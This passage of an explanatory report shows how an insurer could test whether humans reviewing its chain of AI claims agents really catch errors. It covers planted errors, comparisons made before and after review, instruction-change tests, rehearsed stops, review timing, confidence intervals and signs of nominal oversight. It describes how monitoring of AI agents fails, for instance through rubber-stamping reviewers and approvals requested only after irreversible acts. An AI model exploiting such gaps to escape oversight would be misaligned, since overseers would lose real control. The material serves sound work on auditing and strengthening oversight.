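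A hit rate on its own can mislead too. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on tests of how well people use AI, warns that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. Imagine two officers who each stop 80% of wrong decisions. The first also stops 10% of right ones, and the second stops 50%. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

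where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The first officer scores 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 and the second 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. An officer who stopped right and wrong decisions equally often would score zero.

Their criterion, or readiness to stop a decision, is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

This gives 0.22 for the first officer and −0.42 for the second, who needs less evidence to stop a decision. If about 88 of 100 high-stakes claims are decided correctly, the second officer would hold up 44 of those correct decisions and the first about nine. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is. The insurer's officers should therefore be readier to stop a refusal that would leave a family homeless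 than one about a broken window.

### Confidence, activity and time

Asking reviewers how well they did is not much help. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a hidden defect.

Activity logs can be just as misleading. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in only 35 tasks did targeted checks produce evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those the participant didn't recognise what the evidence meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should be zero. An officer at the insurer could similarly open the policy, the invoice and the cost estimate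 without looking at the plumber's report.

Review time is somewhat more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the gap may be time spent fixing the defect, so a long review is weak evidence of a good one. But an officer who approves a refusal in ten seconds can't have read the plumber's report.

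### Five tests

Testing whether oversight changes outcomes requires introducing a change and observing the result. The insurer could run four such tests and use timing as an easy supplement.

| Test | What a failure shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors | Reviewers let errors of that kind through under those conditions | Review time, and staff to prepare realistic files |
| Compare outcomes with and without the reviewer | Review doesn't improve decisions, perhaps because new mistakes cancel out the corrections | About 67 hours of experienced handlers' time for 200 claims |
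| Change a human instruction | The manager's rules don't reach the agent that acts | A copy of the chain and 200 runs |
| Rehearse a stop | The officer can't prevent harm in time, or the chain doesn't restart safely | A half-hour delay for about 42 claims |
| Time the reviews | Reviewers can't have read the evidence | Little money, but possibly the reviewers' trust |

**Planted errors.** The Dutch authority recommends that companies regularly test their reviewers with planted errors, which it calls "mystery shopping". *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists a similar exercise as an option. The insurer should plant some errors in the intake agent's summary and let the other agents carry them forward, so that they reach the reviewer in the same form as a real mistake would. The harness has to stop these test cases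 from producing a real letter or payment, and keep them out of the file of settled claims.

Knowing that a reviewer missed an error doesn't show why she missed it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available in time from whether the person can notice them. The insurer could give the reviewer the same file again with no time limit. If she now finds the error, her workload or attention was probably the problem. Training her won't help if the plumber's report isn't on her screen.

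**Comparing decisions before and after review.** The insurer can measure the reviewer's effect by recording the chain's decision before she sees it. It doesn't need to withhold review from high-stakes claims to create a comparison group, and it shouldn't. Recording the chain's decision first also keeps her corrections from hiding weak agents. Experienced handlers then settle the same claims by hand, without knowing either decision, to provide a standard for judging both. Suppose the chain was right on 177 of 200 claims and the reviewed decisions were right on 190. The reviewers might have corrected 16 of the 23 errors and changed three correct decisions to wrong ones, for a net gain of 13.

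The Dutch authority also suggests occasionally giving reviewers a case to decide without the algorithm. If an officer decides well alone but accepts the agents' mistakes, the insurer could have her record her own view before she sees their output, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

Changing an instruction tests whether the claims manager has any control over cases she never sees. In a copy of the chain that can't send anything, she changes her rule to "pay for all hidden leaks". Staff run 50 past refusals involving hidden leaks and 50 involving visible ones, under both the old rule and the new. Only the hidden-leak outcomes should change. Because models can give different answers to the same input, the runs under the old rule show how many outcomes change by chance. If five hidden-leak refusals change under the new rule and three change under the old one, her instruction has almost no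 effect. A good result shows that the chain follows her rule, but not that the rule is fair.

The insurer could rehearse a stop by redirecting a few test payments to an account it owns and waiting for someone to notice. Staff would record how long it takes to detect the problem, decide to stop the chain, and halt every agent and queue, then compare the total with the 30-minute hold on payments. The officers shouldn't know in advance when a rehearsal will happen, and at least one should happen at three in the morning. Zhu and Cai want evaluations of oversight to cover recovery as well as detection, so staff should also restart the chain and check that it doesn't pay anyone twice.

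Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise when cases become more complex. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by leaving a file open while they do something else. The Dutch authority describes a worse side effect at Polish employment offices. Staff there were told in a handbook that the system recorded every change they made, and they rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors. The insurer should therefore keep review times and approval rates out of bonuses and appraisals.

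### Sixteen errors out of twenty

Suppose the insurer runs a planted-error test over ten working days. Each day, it replaces four of the 50 ordinary claims in the review queue with copies of old high-stakes claims. Two of the copies contain a planted error, and two are sound but look odd, so the insurer can also measure false alarms. The reviewers know that tests take place but not when. At six minutes each, the 40 test files take four hours to review. Because the reviewers don't see the 40 ordinary claims that were replaced, they also miss about three real errors they would have caught.

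They catch 16 of the 20 planted errors, or 80%. With so few cases, luck could have moved that rate a good deal. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. If the insurer repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

The insurer can reasonably conclude that its reviewers catch more than half of errors like these, and far more than the testers in Anthropic's trial did. It can't conclude that they catch more than the 70% it planned on, because 70% is well inside the interval. Of the 100 high-stakes claims, 11 or 12 are wrong, and the reviewers could be missing between one and five of those a day.

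The test also provides little information about any one reviewer, since each of the three saw only about seven planted errors. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of errors. If ten were wrong payment amounts and ten were misread reports, the reviewers might have caught all ten wrong amounts but only six of the misread reports. Their catch rate for misread reports would then be 60%, with an interval of about 31% to 83%. Because success varied so much between defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the insurer should report the catch rate for each kind of error separately.

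If the reviewers caught 160 of 200 planted errors in a larger test, the interval would narrow to about 74% to 85%, but reviewing just the files with planted errors would take 20 hours. For most purposes, a small test that continues through the year is more useful. Two planted errors a day add up to about 500 in 250 working days, and a sudden fall in the number caught from 16 in 20 to 8 in 20 would be unlikely to happen by chance.

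### Why one test isn't enough

A test result applies only to the version of the chain that was tested. A new model may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. An insurer that switched from a system like the second to one like the first could need about a third more review time.

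Reviewers' carefulness also changes. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the finding holds, a test conducted just after a well-publicised mistake would overestimate how careful reviewers are in an ordinary week.

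The insurer should therefore repeat the planted-error test whenever it changes a model, an instruction, the reviewers' screen or their caseload. The testing should include a busy day, such as the day after a storm, and use new errors each time, because reviewers will learn to recognise the old ones. The instruction test takes little enough effort to run before every update. The insurer should also rehearse stops again whenever it adds an agent, a supplier or a payment route.

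### How an outsider can recognise nominal oversight

A company may not realise that its oversight is nominal. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions without appreciating it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. An outside auditor therefore can't rely on the company's own description, and should look for these signs:

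- Reviewers nearly always agree with the system and can't show what they examined. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), companies' regular risk reports should flag this combination. The auditor could pick ten approvals and ask which documents the officer opened.
- Reviewers study one outcome and click through the other. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes hiring managers who weigh up successful candidates but may reject others with a click because of a low score. At the insurer, officers might examine large payments closely and wave refusals through.
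- Disagreeing with the system means extra paperwork or trouble with a manager. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, an intermediary tells those assessing insurance claims not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.
- Overrides have no effect. The letter goes out anyway, or the refusal stays in the file of settled claims. If the system asks for approval only after an irreversible act, Zhu and Cai call this notification, not control.
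- The only people the company can name are those who designed the system. Under the ICO's draft guidance, design work doesn't by itself count as meaningful involvement, because it comes before any real decision, as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports. A manager's rules can still control a chain, but the company should have to prove it with the instruction test.
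- The company has no test results, or changed nothing after a bad one. The ICO expects a written plan with a sample size, a target and a tolerance, a log of overrides with reasons, and reports to senior management.

Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. For example, if the agents are very accurate, good reviewers will agree with them nearly all the time. The auditor can test whether the reviewers catch errors by planting 20 of her own, without telling them which files the errors are in. If the reviewers catch only two, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 3% to 30%, so she can reject the claim that they stop most errors of that kind.
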